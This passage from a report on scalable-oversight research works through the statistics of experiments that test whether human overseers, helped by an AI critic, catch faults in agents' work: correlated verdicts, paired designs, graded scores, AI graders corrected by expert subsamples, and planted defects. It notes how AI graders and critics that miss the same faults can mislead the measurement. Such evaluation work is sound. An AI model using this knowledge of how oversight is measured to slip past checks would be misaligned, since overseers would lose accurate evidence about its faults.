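With the tie-breaker, a majority verdict is worth the money once the other costs of an episode exceed about $52, or 0.6 times the cost of an expert verdict. *OSReward* (2026) uses a more cautious version for records of agents operating computers. Three annotators judge every record separately, and two senior reviewers discuss only the records on which the three disagree. The whole process, including a later recheck of the hardest cases, took roughly 800 hours.

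Majority votes help less when experts find the same episodes hard. In the extreme case, where all experts are right about the same episodes and wrong about the rest, two extra verdicts don't improve accuracy.

Researchers still need more than one verdict on some episodes, because otherwise they can't tell how reliable their experts are. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students looked for the step that caused an agent to fail. Of the 1,041 records, 294 had more than one annotator. On those, two annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. *Counsel* used three annotators for only the first 15 records, which is too few to estimate an agreement rate to within 10 percentage points.

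### Many verdicts from a few people

So far each overseer has judged one episode. In practice, researchers who have recruited and trained someone will want more than one verdict from them. But a careful person tends to be right more often than a careless one, so ten verdicts from the same person carry less information than ten from different people. If m is the number of verdicts per overseer and r is the correlation between the scores of any two of them, the sample has to grow by a factor of

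1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten verdicts per overseer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 290 episodes per group become about 550, judged by 55 overseers. With 50 verdicts per overseer, the factor is 5.9, and each group needs about 1,700 verdicts from 34 overseers. At this correlation, each group needs at least 29 overseers, however many episodes each person judges.

The sample of 830 per group grows less, because an expert's random mistakes are independent across episodes and dilute the correlation. If the correlation is 0.1 with perfect reference verdicts, it falls to about 0.035 when one fallible expert judges each episode. The sample then grows by about a third, to 1,100 per group.

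Each overseer can also work on some episodes with the critic and on others without it, as participants did in the first sandwiching experiment. Stable differences between people then largely cancel out. But overseers may learn from the critic what to look for and still look for it when they later work without the critic, which makes the critic look less useful than it is.

Like rankings by the same person, rankings of attempts at the same task aren't independent. In one of Falck and colleagues' studies, 19 researchers supplied 76 rankings of attempts at only ten tasks. Where two versions of the AI grader put a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the researchers sided with the rubric version 63% of the time. That result would have been significant if the study had consisted of 76 independent verdicts (p-value about 0.03). After allowing for differences between tasks, Falck and colleagues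 got a p-value of 0.109, so they couldn't rule out chance. Adding more tasks would have helped much more than collecting more rankings for the same ten.

### Showing both groups the same episodes

The largest saving comes from a *paired design*, in which one overseer with the critic and one without it judge the same episode. A single expert verdict then serves both groups. If D is the share of episodes on which the two overseers give different verdicts and g is the visible gap in accuracy, the number of episodes needed is about

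n = 7.85 × (D − g²) / g²

If the overseers make mistakes independently, with accuracies of 70% and 80%, they differ on 38% of episodes. With one expert who is right 82% of the time, the whole experiment needs about 700 expert verdicts instead of 1,660.

The researchers can reduce the cost further by asking an expert only about the episodes on which the overseers differ. Dorner and Hardt point out that the expert's verdict on the other episodes wouldn't affect the comparison, because the overseers are either both right or both wrong. That leaves about 270 expert verdicts, which would cost $23,000 and take 485 hours. If some episodes are easy for both overseers, they might differ on only 20% of episodes, and the researchers would then need about 370 episodes and 75 expert verdicts.

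This calculation probably overestimates the experts' accuracy, because the episodes that overseers disagree about are likely to be hard for experts too. If experts judged only 70% of them correctly, the researchers would need about 1,860 episodes and 700 expert verdicts.

More seriously, the experiment shows which group is better but not how good either group is. If both overseers approve the same dangerous fault, no expert will look at it. A sensible compromise is to have experts check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. A sample of 100 would cost another $8,600 and give a rough idea of how often both overseers are wrong.

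### Asking for a grade instead of a verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't record how confident the overseer was. An overseer who was 55% sure that a faulty report was sound made a much smaller mistake than one who was 95% sure, but both count as wrong. Researchers can instead ask for the probability that the report is sound and score its squared distance from the truth, which is 0 for a faulty report. The first overseer's penalty is then 0.55², or about 0.30, and the second's is 0.95², or about 0.90.

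An experiment that only counts how many scores fall above a cut-off needs more episodes than one that uses the scores themselves. If scores follow a bell curve and the difference between two groups is small, it needs 57% more when the cut-off is the midpoint, and about twice as many when the cut-off separates the worst fifth from the rest.

Graded scores make the result harder to interpret. An AI critic could improve the average score just by making overseers more confident in verdicts they already had right, without changing what anyone accepts or rejects. Experts may also use the scale differently, with one giving a 4 to work that another would give a 2, as the psychiatrists' ratings showed. Researchers can reduce that problem by having the same expert grade work from both groups. It makes sense to use graded scores to detect a difference, then report separately how many decisions changed.

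### Checking a random part of the work

Researchers can also have an AI grader score the overseers on every episode and have experts check a random subset to correct for the grader's errors. For example, suppose overseers judge 1,200 episodes and experts check 200 of them. The grader marks the overseers correct on 78% of the 1,000 unchecked episodes and 79% of the 200 checked ones, but the experts mark them correct on only 71% of the checked ones. The grader therefore overestimates the overseers' accuracy by about 8 points, and subtracting this from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

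Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert time a grader can save. For each episode, an overseer gets one score from the expert's verdict and another from the grader's. If the correlation between the two scores is ρ, the grader can replace at most a share ρ² of the expert verdicts, however many episodes it scores. They prove that ρ² is at most one half when the grader is no more accurate than whatever it helps to score. In an oversight experiment it helps to score the overseers, so a grader that judges the work no better than they do can save at most half of the experts' time.

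The saving is often much smaller than half. The next table applies their formula to overseers who are right 75% of the time. It assumes that the experts are always right and that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the overseers'.

| How often the grader is right | Largest possible saving in expert verdicts |
|---|---|
| 74% | 18% |
| 82% | 34% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 96% | 81% |

Under the simple model of expert error, GDPval's grader falls in the first row, while graders of factual criteria can reach the last row. An AI grader therefore saves the most expert time on factual questions and little on overall quality, where experts are most expensive. Experts' mistakes reduce the saving further. If experts are right 82% of the time, a grader like GDPval's would save only about 6%.

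Dorner and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. They saw savings of more than half only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the limit is a mathematical result and still holds. They note that the limit applies to random sampling, and that savings can be larger when judging a task is much easier than doing it. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts also consistently helped.

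Skipping the expert checks altogether is risky even with a good grader. A grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time could overstate one group's accuracy by 10 points and understate the other's by 10, so it could hide or reverse any true difference of less than 20 points. To be sure of the direction of a 10-point difference, the researchers would need more than 95% agreement in both groups.

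The researchers also have to estimate the correction separately for each group. If the AI critic and the grader miss the same faults, the grader will overrate overseers who use the critic more than those who work alone, and a shared correction would leave much of that advantage in place. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing work into the estimate, and lets them differ between kinds of output. That should help with a grader whose accuracy varies, but rates measured on overseers working alone may be wrong for overseers with a critic. With either method, every unchecked episode still needs an overseer's verdict, so the saving is only worthwhile when overseers are much cheaper than experts.

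Another option is to have a model draft each verdict for people to correct. *Failure as a Process* (2026) did this for 1,794 agent records with more than 63,000 steps, which would have been too expensive to annotate by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each complete record. They agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, but some of that agreement may come from the model because both started from the same draft. An oversight experiment that used such labels as reference verdicts could reward overseers for deferring to a similar model. Having experts label a random sample without the draft would show how much the draft influences people's labels.

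### Paying for the answer in advance

When researchers plant defects, experts or tests confirm each one once, before the experiment, and nobody has to judge the faulty episodes afterwards. The reference verdicts on those episodes are also much more reliable, so the researchers need about 290 faulty episodes per group, instead of 830, to detect a rise in the detection rate from 70% to 80%.

The saving is even larger when natural faults are rare. If 5% of an agent's episodes contain a serious fault, the researchers would need about 5,800 episodes per group to get 290 faulty ones, and an expert would have to find them. With planted defects, they can make half of the episodes faulty. Overseers may notice the high fault rate and become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the measured detection rate could be too high.

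The same episodes can also be reused for years. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executives' decisions, relied on human evaluators and warns that extending such a test to newer models becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A new panel would give different results. Researchers with a set of validated defects can use it to test a new oversight method without hiring a panel, although the agents that produced the work will become outdated.

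Researchers who plant defects give up evidence about natural faults, which may be harder to notice. They also need episodes without planted defects, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every planted one. Those episodes may still contain natural defects, so experts are needed to judge whether an overseer's objection is a false alarm or a real discovery. Researchers can keep the cost down by sending experts only the objections that don't match a planted defect.
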